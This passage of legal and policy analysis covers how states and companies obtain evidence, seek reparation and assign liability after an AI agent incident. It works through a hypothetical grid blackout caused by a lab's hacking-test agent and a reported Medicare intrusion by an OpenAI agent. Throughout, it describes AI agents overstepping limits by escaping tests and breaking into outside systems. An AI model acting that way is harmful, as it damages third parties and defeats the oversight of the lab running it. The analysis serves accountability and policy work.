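To read the data, B normally needs mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence in a criminal case. B's police describe the suspected offence and the records they want, and B's justice ministry sends the request to its counterpart in A. For this kind of request, A may also require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A's prosecutors obtain a court order if they need one and serve it on the lab, which may contest it. Any records return through the same offices. In 2014 the committee that represents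 the convention's parties found that replies normally took six to 24 months.

Article 32 of the convention lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking its government if the data is public, or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. According to the committee's guidance, a provider can seldom give valid consent on behalf of its users. But a lab that tested its own model needs nobody else's permission, so its consent should be enough. If the lab refuses, Article 32 gives B no power to compel it.

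The Second Additional Protocol would let B's authorities ask a provider in another country directly for a customer's name and payment details. They could get connection records through that country's government, which would have 45 days to serve the order. The provider would then have up to 45 more days to answer. In an emergency (an imminent risk to someone's life or safety), B's authorities could also obtain stored content through the 24/7 network. B should check whether the protocol is in force before relying on it. The United States signed it in 2022, but signing alone does not oblige a state to carry it out.

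These faster procedures are designed for companies that hold other people's data. B could use them to learn quickly that the lab rented the server in C. But B would then want the lab's own records, which the procedures were not designed to obtain.

Australia would have had the same difficulty with its agreement with the United States, which lets Australian authorities send an order directly to an American provider. The agreement covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access carries two. It applies to data that a company holds while providing a service to the public, so it would not cover the records of a private training run. Australia also cannot use it to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. The agreement would be much more useful if an Australian had used ChatGPT to commit a serious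 hacking offence, because Australia could demand that user's chats.

The EU's e-evidence rules are also aimed mainly at customers' data, so they probably do not cover records of a lab's private test. Even their emergency deadline is two hours longer than the blackout in the grid case.

The UN convention's cooperation chapter provides for a 24/7 network, data preservation, mutual assistance and joint investigations. It also covers electronic evidence of other crimes that carry at least four years in prison, but it has no equivalent of Article 32 of the Budapest Convention. If A were China, which is not a party to the Budapest Convention, B would have to go through the Chinese government even if the lab wanted to help.

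### When there may have been no crime

All five instruments serve criminal cases. The Budapest Convention ties its powers to "specific criminal investigations or proceedings", and the others contain similar limits. Most hacking offences require intent, so a state harmed by an accident could be unable to compel evidence.

The difficulty arises only after an investigation has begun, because police can open one on suspicion, without proof that anyone intended the intrusion. During the blackout, B sees a stranger using an operator's login to open switches, which looks like a crime in any country. B can immediately ask for the lab's records to be preserved and honestly describe a suspected attack.

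If the lab says the harm was an accident, A's prosecutors may ask what offence B is still investigating, and a convincing explanation from the lab makes that question harder to answer. B can reply that it has not seen the records that would show whether the explanation is true, and a fair prosecutor should accept this at first. But if the early records support the lab, B will find it difficult to justify further requests, even if those records also suggest that the lab was badly careless.

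Australia did not get that far because its federal police reportedly received no formal complaint. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in November Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Without an investigation, Australia had no basis for using these treaties and depended on what OpenAI chose to provide. That was a reasonable risk with a company that had come forward, but a formal complaint in September would have let the police ask for records to be preserved without committing anyone to a prosecution.

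Criminal evidence may also come with restrictions. Under the Budapest Convention, A can sometimes supply records on the condition that B use them only for the investigation named in the request. B might then have messages proving that A's regulator ignored a warning but be unable to use them in a claim against A.

### Civil courts and regulators

Civil law can provide access to records without requiring a crime, and US law is unusually generous in this respect. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to produce documents for use in a proceeding before a foreign or international tribunal. Foreign governments and private parties with an interest in the case can apply. In a 2004 dispute between the chipmakers Intel and AMD, the Supreme Court held that the foreign proceeding need not have begun, as long as it is reasonably contemplated.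 The foreign body in that dispute was the European Commission, acting as a competition regulator.

B's grid company could therefore ask a court in California for an American lab's transcripts while it prepared a lawsuit in B. The judge has wide discretion and may refuse a request that is too intrusive. The company would also need a genuine proceeding in which to use the transcripts. Australia's rapid review would probably not have counted, because it could not decide anyone's rights or liabilities. A planned claim for the cost of closing the portal might have counted, though a judge could reasonably ask why the claimant needed a lab's research records to recover a small sum.

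The grid company could also sue the lab in an American court and demand documents. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must normally keep the relevant evidence, and the court can penalise it if it doesn't. A well-drafted letter threatening to sue can therefore help preserve the transcript, and B's lawyers should send one in the first week.

A civil court can order an AI lab to disclose records on a very large scale. In a copyright case unrelated to hacking, OpenAI failed to stop a court from giving 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to lawyers for the media organisations suing it, Information Age reports.

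Australian courts have similar powers, but these powers are harder to use against a company abroad. Sparke Helmore notes that people affected by a data breach could use court-ordered disclosure or a subpoena to gather information for a privacy claim. Nobody has found that the Medicare agent reached individual medical records, so a privacy claim would be hard to start.

Outside the United States, B might use the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, under which a court in one country asks another country to obtain evidence for a civil case. More than 60 states have joined, including China. But the request goes through A's authorities, who may refuse it on grounds of sovereignty or security. Many members also limit pretrial requests for documents.

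Regulators can sometimes demand records without a crime or a lawsuit. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide information, and it can evaluate the model. If B were in the EU, the Commission might obtain information that B's police could not. But the Act may not cover an unreleased model.

Australia also has a Cyber Incident Review Board, created under a 2024 law to examine serious or novel incidents without assigning blame. It can require organisations involved in an incident to produce documents, but this would be harder to enforce against a company in California. The law also limits the use of information given to the board as evidence against the organisation that provided it, so the board is better suited to learning from an accident than to building a claim for compensation.

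### The grid case with an uncooperative home state

Suppose A's government refuses every request because the lab also does defence work. The Budapest Convention allows A to refuse if it considers its security at risk, and no outside body can order it to reconsider.

B should turn first to C, whose police can order the hosting company to hand over the customer's details and the copied disk. They can do this under C's own criminal law at this stage, because they still have a suspected attack to investigate. If the lab ran the agent on the hosting company's server, the disk may contain much of the transcript. If the server only relayed commands from A, the disk may show what the agent did but not why.

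The lab might cooperate even if its government will not. It has customers and a reputation to protect, and its executives may want to prove that they did not order the blackout. But the government can make cooperation illegal. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval. American law has no general ban on sharing test records, though a lab might need an export licence to share the model itself.

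A's courts may also be more helpful than its ministers. If A were the United States, B could apply to a federal court under section 1782 without the Justice Department's permission. The government might object that the documents contained military secrets, but it would have to persuade a judge. In a country whose courts follow the government's wishes, B would have little hope of getting the transcript this way.

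An international court would not solve the problem. The ICJ can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it can ask a government for documents but cannot search its offices. If the government refused, B would have to rely on circumstantial evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal.

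### What labs may object to

A lab will probably object that transcripts contain trade secrets. They often do, since they can reveal how the lab trains and instructs its models, and a competitor could use a large collection of them to train its own. This is a good reason to limit what B receives and who may read it, but a poor reason to withhold the transcript of one run that cut off two million customers. Courts routinely let lawyers and experts examine confidential documents under orders that forbid them to share the contents.

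Users' privacy is a stronger objection when police want to know what a hacker asked a chatbot to do than it is in the Medicare and grid cases. A broad request about the hacker could expose thousands of innocent people's conversations, while the Medicare and grid runs were internal and had no customers. A lab might have mixed real users' data into its training material, but it could remove that data before sharing the transcript.

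The most serious objection is that a complete transcript of the grid intrusion would give readers instructions for repeating it. B's response team needs those details to make repairs, but a judge deciding whether the lab was careless usually doesn't need working attack code.

Lawyers may also claim legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with a client. Privilege may cover a lawyer's report on the accident, but generally not the underlying logs, so B should ask for the logs.

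### Retention, outside investigators and joint inquiries

None of these powers helps if the lab has already deleted the records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed some of its high-risk rules, and they would not cover most internal tests. Under a 90-day duty, OpenAI could have deleted the record in the Medicare case on 17 September, two days after Australia confirmed the weakness and five days before officials were briefed.

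Keeping records for six months would have been enough for that incident, but perhaps not for others. Pearlman reports that OpenAI's review covers tests going back to November 2025. A lab that kept records for only six months would have lost everything from before April by the time Kwon described the review in October 2026. Keeping records for at least a year seems sensible for agents that can reach the internet or that a lab is testing for hacking ability.

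A leading lab can afford the storage. At about two US cents per gigabyte per month, 50 petabytes would cost around US$1 million a month, roughly what OpenAI was spending on its search every two days. Customers' conversations should have shorter retention limits, because keeping them creates a privacy risk.

Australia's plans don't clearly require AI companies to keep records of what their agents did. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering for these companies, including rapid notification and independent evaluation of models. Record-keeping is not on the list, although a company cannot give a detailed notification without it.

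A retention law could also require labs to deposit a digital fingerprint of each log with an outside body when the run ends. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different code. In the grid case, the deposit would make it much harder for the lab or A's government to replace the agent's instructions in the log afterwards without detection. It would not help if somebody had falsified the log before depositing the fingerprint.

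B would still want someone independent to read the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a partial precedent. It appeared 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, far faster than most requests for mutual legal assistance. But OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily, and OpenAI set the terms. In a dispute between states, both governments should agree on the investigators. The investigators would need the right to copy original records, question staff, and publish their findings without the lab's approval.

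Such people may be hard to find. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set skill requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents, Information Age reports. PM&C recommends exploring secondments and technical placements at AI companies. These could teach officials to read a lab's records, but an official who has just worked at OpenAI should not lead an inquiry into it.

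Aviation offers a good model for a joint inquiry. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the safety investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered may send representatives. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In an AI incident, B would lead, and A and C would take part. But airliners already carry flight recorders, which investigators can usually recover from the wreckage. An AI treaty would have to require labs to keep equivalent records and give investigators a right to see them.

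Police can also form joint teams under both the Second Additional Protocol and the UN convention. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated together. Russia did not cooperate, but in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence, using intercepted calls, photographs and wreckage gathered outside Russia. B and C could work together in the same way, but they would have a much harder time replacing the lab's transcript, because there may be no other copy.

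## Who pays, and what a harmed state may do

The blackout cost B's grid company and its customers US$300 million, and there are three ways to seek the money. B can claim it from A under international law. The grid company and its customers can sue the lab. A compensation scheme could pay without proof of fault, as treaties already provide for damage from satellites and nuclear accidents, but no such treaty covers AI. Meanwhile, B may want to put pressure on A or disable the agent's server in C, and needs a legal ground for each.

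### What a responsible state owes

A owes B reparation only if A has committed an internationally wrongful act. If the lab is private, that most likely means a breach of due diligence. Articles 30 to 39 in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the consequences. A must stop the breach if it is still going on, which lawyers call cessation. It must also make full reparation, in one or more of three forms:

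- Restitution restores the earlier situation. A could make the lab delete data that the agent copied, but nobody can give B back six hours of electricity.
- Compensation covers damage that B can express in money, including lost profits if B can establish them.
- Satisfaction is for injury that the other two forms cannot make good. It is usually an acknowledgement or an apology.

OpenAI's apology to Australia was not satisfaction in this sense, because a company made it and no state had accepted responsibility.

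Compensation falls if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the injury, so A would ask how the agent got an operator's login. B would also have to show that A's carelessness caused the loss. The ICJ relaxed this requirement in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo US$325 million of the more than US$11 billion that Congo had claimed. In a district that Uganda had occupied, the court made Uganda prove that its failures had not caused a given injury. But that reasoning depended on the occupation, so B would probably have to prove causation itself.

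A state that wins its case may still not be paid. In 1949 the ICJ awarded Britain £843,947 for the ships and sailors lost in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused to pay and settled only in the 1990s, for US$2 million. B might also be unable to bring a case at all. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so if A were one of them, B would need A's consent or a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the dispute.

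Governments sometimes pay compensation without accepting a legal duty to do so. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay US$61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when a US warship shot down an airliner by mistake, without admitting liability. A might prefer to settle with B on similar terms, especially if a trial would expose what its officials knew about the lab.

### Countermeasures against A

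If A refuses to make reparation, B may take countermeasures. It could suspend flights that an aviation agreement guarantees to A's airlines, for example, or hold back a payment that it owes A. The International Law Commission (2001) explains the conditions in its commentary:

- A must have committed a wrongful act first. B acts "at its peril" and becomes the wrongdoer if it has judged A wrongly.
- B must call on A to comply, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice for urgent steps, such as freezing assets that A could otherwise withdraw from B's banks within hours.
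- The measures must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force. They also must not violate fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats.
- They must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, because their purpose is to make A comply and not to punish it.
- B must suspend them if the wrongful act has ended and a court that can bind both states is hearing the dispute in good faith.

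A response can be proportionate without matching the original loss. In the 1970s France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris. The United States responded with an order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal accepted the order, although it could have cost the French more than the original dispute cost Pan Am, because a principle of aviation policy was also at stake. But in 1997 the ICJ rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, a response to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

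B's main difficulty is the first condition. A may deny that due diligence is binding, and the records that would show whether A was careless are in A. If B suspends flights and a tribunal later finds that A took reasonable care, B will owe A compensation. Australia was in a weaker position than B in the Medicare case because the United States had not clearly committed a wrongful act.

A harmed state can also take countermeasures on computer networks. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that victim states may need software that responds within seconds, and that lawyers should judge such responses with some leniency if the state took precautions. These include mapping an adversary's network beforehand, using a second system to monitor the first, reviewing performance regularly, and helping to repair any needless damage, even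 in third countries. Margulies acknowledges that part of this duty to take precautions is a proposal for what the law should become.

The duty to repair is a good idea, whatever its legal status. The case for a fast automatic countermeasure is weaker, because the legal right to take one depends on what A did. Software that recognises a hostile login in milliseconds cannot work out that quickly whether A's government failed to supervise a lab.

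### Disabling the server in C

During the blackout, B may want to break into the server in C and shut it down. B could not justify this to C as a countermeasure against A. The International Law Commission states that countermeasures excuse only breaches of obligations owed to the responsible state. If B also breaches an obligation it owes to C, C can still complain.

A state can plead necessity even when no one has done wrong. Under Article 25, a state may breach an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and a state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea. The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its territorial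 waters, to burn off the oil, and nobody protested.

| Ground | Who must have done wrong? | Does it cover the server in C? |
|---|---|---|
| C's consent | Nobody | Yes, within the limits C sets |
| Countermeasure against A | A | No |
| Countermeasure against C | C, for example by refusing to act on B's call | Possibly, if B also meets the other conditions |
| Necessity | Nobody | Only if the danger continues and B has no other way to stop it |

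Given the timeline of the grid case, a plea of necessity would fail, because B could protect its grid by cutting remote access and C's hosting company suspended the server when asked.

The plea of necessity would be much stronger if the agent kept finding new ways in, hospital generators were running low, and nobody in C answered the phone. Germany and the Netherlands both accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations. B would still have to limit the damage to that one server and might owe the hosting company compensation for any loss. C could reply that B's weak security had contributed to the danger.

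If B shares the British view that sovereignty is not a rule in itself, it could also argue that disabling one server breaks no international obligation and so needs no excuse. B's officers might still commit a crime under C's law. The grid company should not try to disable the server at all, because only states can rely on countermeasures or necessity.

### Suing the lab

A civil suit avoids most of these questions. The grid company has to show only that the lab is liable for its own conduct, not that A did anything wrong. A leading lab can probably afford to pay.

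The company must first choose a court. B's courts will often accept the case because the damage happened there. A's courts have the advantage of being able to reach the lab's records and bank accounts, but the company has to pick the right court within A. In March 2026 a Texas court refused to hear an unrelated trade secrets suit against the security company CrowdStrike because CrowdStrike's principal place of business is in California, even though much of its workforce is in Austin (Bloomberg Law, *CrowdStrike Defeats Texas Trade Secrets Case Tied to 2024 Outage*, 2026).

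American judges may also decide that a foreign claimant's case belongs in the claimant's own courts. After a gas leak from a plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The judge decided in 1986 that Indian courts were the better place for the case. India had asked for more than US$3 billion, but settled for US$470 million in 1989.

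Wherever the case is heard, the court will often apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, in this case B's. In most legal systems, the court would then ask whether the lab was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. Independent Tribune reports that legal experts expect suits over escaped agents to depend on this question, and that each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology.

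The lab could still argue that it took reasonable precautions, that the agent's commands did not cause the whole loss, or that others share the blame. The grid company might have allowed remote logins without a second check, and the maker of its control software might have left a flaw unfixed. Each defendant could then sue the others.

The largest obstacle may be the rule on purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. An English case from 1972 closely resembles the blackout. Workers digging up a road cut the cable that supplied a steel factory, and the power was off for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches it could have made with power.

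Under that rule, a butcher in B could recover the cost of spoiled meat, but the hairdresser next door could not recover a lost afternoon of business. In 2019, California's supreme court similarly rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby. French law has no general rule of this kind. The grid company's own claim might depend on whether a court regards altered control software as damaged property.

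Strict product liability would probably not help. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, mainly for injury and damage to private property, and the lab never put this agent on the market.

If the grid company wins in B, it may need A's courts to enforce the judgment. Many American states recognise foreign money judgments if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction over the defendant. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 would make enforcement more predictable, but the United States has signed but not ratified it. For this kind of claim, the convention mainly covers injury and damage to tangible property caused by an act in the country whose court gave the judgment, so a lab could object that it had acted in A. The company could avoid these problems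 by suing in A from the start.

### What happened after the CrowdStrike outage

The closest precedent for an accident of this kind is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI agent. CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for its Falcon security software. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). The outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. As far as is publicly known, no government claimed compensation from the United States, CrowdStrike's home state. The best-known lawsuits are all in American courts.

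| Who sued | What they alleged | Where the case stood by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | CrowdStrike misled them about its testing | Dismissed in January; final |
| Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | Directors and officers failed in their duties | Dismissed in March and April |
| Airline passengers | Negligence and public nuisance | Dismissed in 2025; appeal rejected in May |
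| Delta Air Lines | Gross negligence, computer trespass and other wrongs | Exchange of evidence under way |

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report of March 2026, describes these suits. Of the plaintiffs, the passengers most resemble B's electricity customers, since most had no contract with CrowdStrike. They lost because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal without giving reasons. *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the passengers asked the full court in June to rehear the case. The deregulation law applies only to air travel, so their defeat is little evidence of how a court would treat people whose power went out.

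Delta's position is more like the grid company's. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and put its loss at US$550 million, though it saved US$50 million on fuel, Gizmodo reports. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue much of its suit against CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the ruling as narrower, because she threw out several serious claims and Delta's contract may cap its damages.

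B's grid company has no contract with the lab, so no clause limits what it can claim, but it should expect the lab to blame it for any slow recovery. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* notes that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and refusal of help. The grid company would be wise to accept any reasonable offer of help from the lab and keep a record of it.

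By the end of April 2026, almost two years after the outage, CrowdStrike had recorded about US$196 million in legal, professional and other expenses from it, after insurance. None of the suits it listed had produced an award of damages. CrowdStrike describes the settlements it offered to some customers as "immaterial" and expects its insurers to cover them entirely.

Victims can also claim on their own insurance, which is often faster, but insurers may dispute the claim. United Airlines' cyber insurer argues that it owes nothing for the outage because third parties have already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. B's grid company could face a different objection, because since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required cyber policies to exclude some of the worst state-backed attacks. If an insurer suspected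 A's government of causing the blackout, the company might have to prove that it was an accident before being paid.

### Schemes that pay without proof of fault

Governments have sometimes decided that victims of a dangerous technology should not have to prove carelessness. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if a private company launched the object. The victim's government presents the claim through diplomats and does not have to go to the other country's courts first.

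Canada relied on the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over its northern territories in January 1978. The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed just over C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada got about half of its claim and 21 per cent of its costs, even though the satellite was known to be Soviet and Canada did not have to prove fault. The convention provides for a claims commission if negotiations fail, but the commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that.

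A similar treaty for AI would spare B the argument about due diligence and give A a strong reason to make labs carry insurance, as the United States does with companies that launch rockets. But the convention covers death, injury and property damage, and probably would not cover lost business.

Nuclear treaties make the company that runs a nuclear plant liable, not its government. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator must pay even if nobody proves it was at fault, and victims normally cannot sue anyone else, such as the firm that built the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, within fixed time limits. Operators must have insurance, and many countries cap how much an operator owes.

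Public money can then supplement the operator's insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) lists the layers in the Paris system as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together, for a total of €1.5 billion. A loss of US$300 million would fit within the first layer. But the treaties help only between countries that have joined compatible ones. The Soviet Union belonged to neither system when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for the fallout.

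In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed general principles for hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. Under these principles, each state should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. It should hold the operator liable without requiring proof of fault, require insurance or other financial security, and ensure that more money is available if those sources fall short. It should also give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own citizens.

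These principles closely match what B needs, but they are not binding. They also cover only harm through physical consequences, so B would have to repeat its argument that opening switches by computer is physical. Few governments have turned them into law for a new technology, and B would benefit only if A had done so before the accident.

### Proposals for an AI scheme

Tran studied nuclear, vaccine, financial and environmental schemes to see what could work for AI, and found four features worth considering. The study deliberately does not propose a particular institution, so the tests below apply the simplest form of each feature to the cases.

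Strict liability would make a lab pay without proof that it was negligent. It suits the grid case because B's lawyers would need far fewer of the lab's internal records, though they would still have to show that the lab's agent caused the blackout. Tran notes the objection that strict liability is unfair for risks nobody can predict and could slow the industry down. That objection has some force for a small firm that builds a product on somebody else's model, but little for a lab that deliberately tests a hacking agent and can choose how well to isolate it.

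Channelling would send every claim to one responsible party. Tran considers it almost unworkable for AI, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it to use. That view is too pessimistic for internal tests. In the Medicare and grid cases, the lab built the agent, gave it the task and ran it. A rule that channels liability to whoever runs the agent would make the lab liable in both cases, and would make outside testers liable for their own mistakes. Some testing firms could not pay US$300 million, though, so they would need insurance or a guarantee from the lab that hired them.

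A pooled fund would pay victims when nobody can identify the operator, or when the operator is bankrupt. It is the best option for a blackout caused by an unidentified person running a downloaded model. Tran worries that such funds let companies keep the profits while taxpayers bear the losses, but labs could finance the fund themselves. If ten labs split the cost of one US$300 million accident every ten years equally, each would pay US$3 million a year, plus administrative costs. Accidents could be much more frequent than that, and insurers have almost no history to base an estimate on.

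Finally, countries could share the largest losses, as in the Paris system. Tran doubts that this is feasible while the United States and China compete over AI, and argues that powerful countries may prefer to leave foreign victims with the costs. China joined neither nuclear system, which supports Tran's doubt. B does not need such an arrangement for a US$300 million loss, but might for a week-long blackout.

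Tran also groups attacks on critical infrastructure with financial crises, as complex, fast-moving emergencies that governments have to manage. The blackout itself fits that description. Once it is over, however, B has a list of victims and a fairly clear bill, and insurers handle that sort of loss well. An insurer could also require an isolated network and complete logs before it covered a lab's tests, which would provide some of the supervision that home states have neglected.

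### The US$300 million by each route

Suppose the loss divides as follows.

| Who lost it | How | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grid company | Checking and restoring its control systems | US$10 million |
| Grid company | Lost sales and rebates to customers | US$30 million |
| Customers | Spoiled food and ruined goods | US$50 million |
| Customers | Lost business and working time | US$210 million |

Suppose that B has already proved whose agent it was, and that A agrees to go to court. If B has a 40 per cent chance of proving a breach of due diligence and then a 50 per cent chance of proving that the breach caused the loss, its claim against A has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent chance of success.

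Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a court finds the lab negligent. If it does, assume that it cuts the grid company's damages by 20 per cent for poor login security, that it treats the US$10 million for the control systems as property damage, and that every customer has joined the suit. Under the English approach to purely economic loss, the grid company could then recover US$8 million and the customers US$50 million. Under a more generous law, they could recover US$32 million and US$260 million respectively.

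| Route | Who pays | If the claim succeeds | Average, given the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State claim, A accepts a court | A | US$300 million | US$60 million |
| State claim, A refuses | A, if it chooses to | Whatever A offers | Perhaps nothing |
| Suit under the English approach | The lab and its insurers | US$58 million | US$35 million |
| Suit under a more generous law | The lab and its insurers | US$292 million | US$175 million |
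| No-fault scheme for physical damage | The operator's insurers or a fund | US$60 million | Nothing today, because no scheme exists |
| No-fault scheme that includes lost business | The operator's insurers or a fund | US$300 million | Nothing today |

These sums are alternatives, since no one can recover the same loss twice, and they leave out legal costs and years of delay. The odds are guesses, but changing them would not alter two of the results. First, the rule on lost business matters more than the rule on fault. A no-fault scheme that excluded lost business would pay far less than an ordinary negligence suit under a law that allowed claims for it. Second, the assumption that every customer sues is very optimistic, because the average customer lost only US$130. If the grid company sued alone under the English approach, it could expect about US$5 million, less than 2 per cent of the total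 loss.

B could improve on this by letting customers sue as a group, or by passing a law that makes whoever runs an agent liable for the lost business it causes. Such a law would have to be in place before the accident. As things stand, the lab would most likely pay a settlement of tens of millions of dollars, and A would pay nothing.

### Fines and market access

B can also pressure the lab without winning a case. Under the EU's AI Act, a lab with US$20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to US$600 million, twice the loss in the grid case, for failing to meet its reporting obligations. But the fine would go into public funds, not to the people who lost power. B could write its own law so that a regulator reduces the fine if the lab compensates those people promptly.

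B could also stop buying the lab's products, or bar it from the market until it pays. If this breaches no obligation to A, it is what the International Law Commission calls retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Retorsion is much safer than a countermeasure because B doesn't have to prove that A did anything wrong. But B may have promised market access in a trade agreement. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to get authorisation before they suspend trade commitments in a dispute, although B could try to rely on an exception for essential security interests.

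How well this works depends mostly on the size of B's market. If the lab makes a profit of US$100 million a year in B, paying the whole US$300 million would cost it three years' profit, and it may well stay. If it makes US$2 million a year, it would need 150 years to earn the money back and would probably leave. A might also retaliate. The US government has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules it considers unfair to American companies.

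Australia's market seems to have been large enough to influence OpenAI, since the company offered help and money before anyone had established that it owed anything. A smaller state would have a better chance of a similar offer if it belonged to a trading bloc that could close a much larger market to the AI company.
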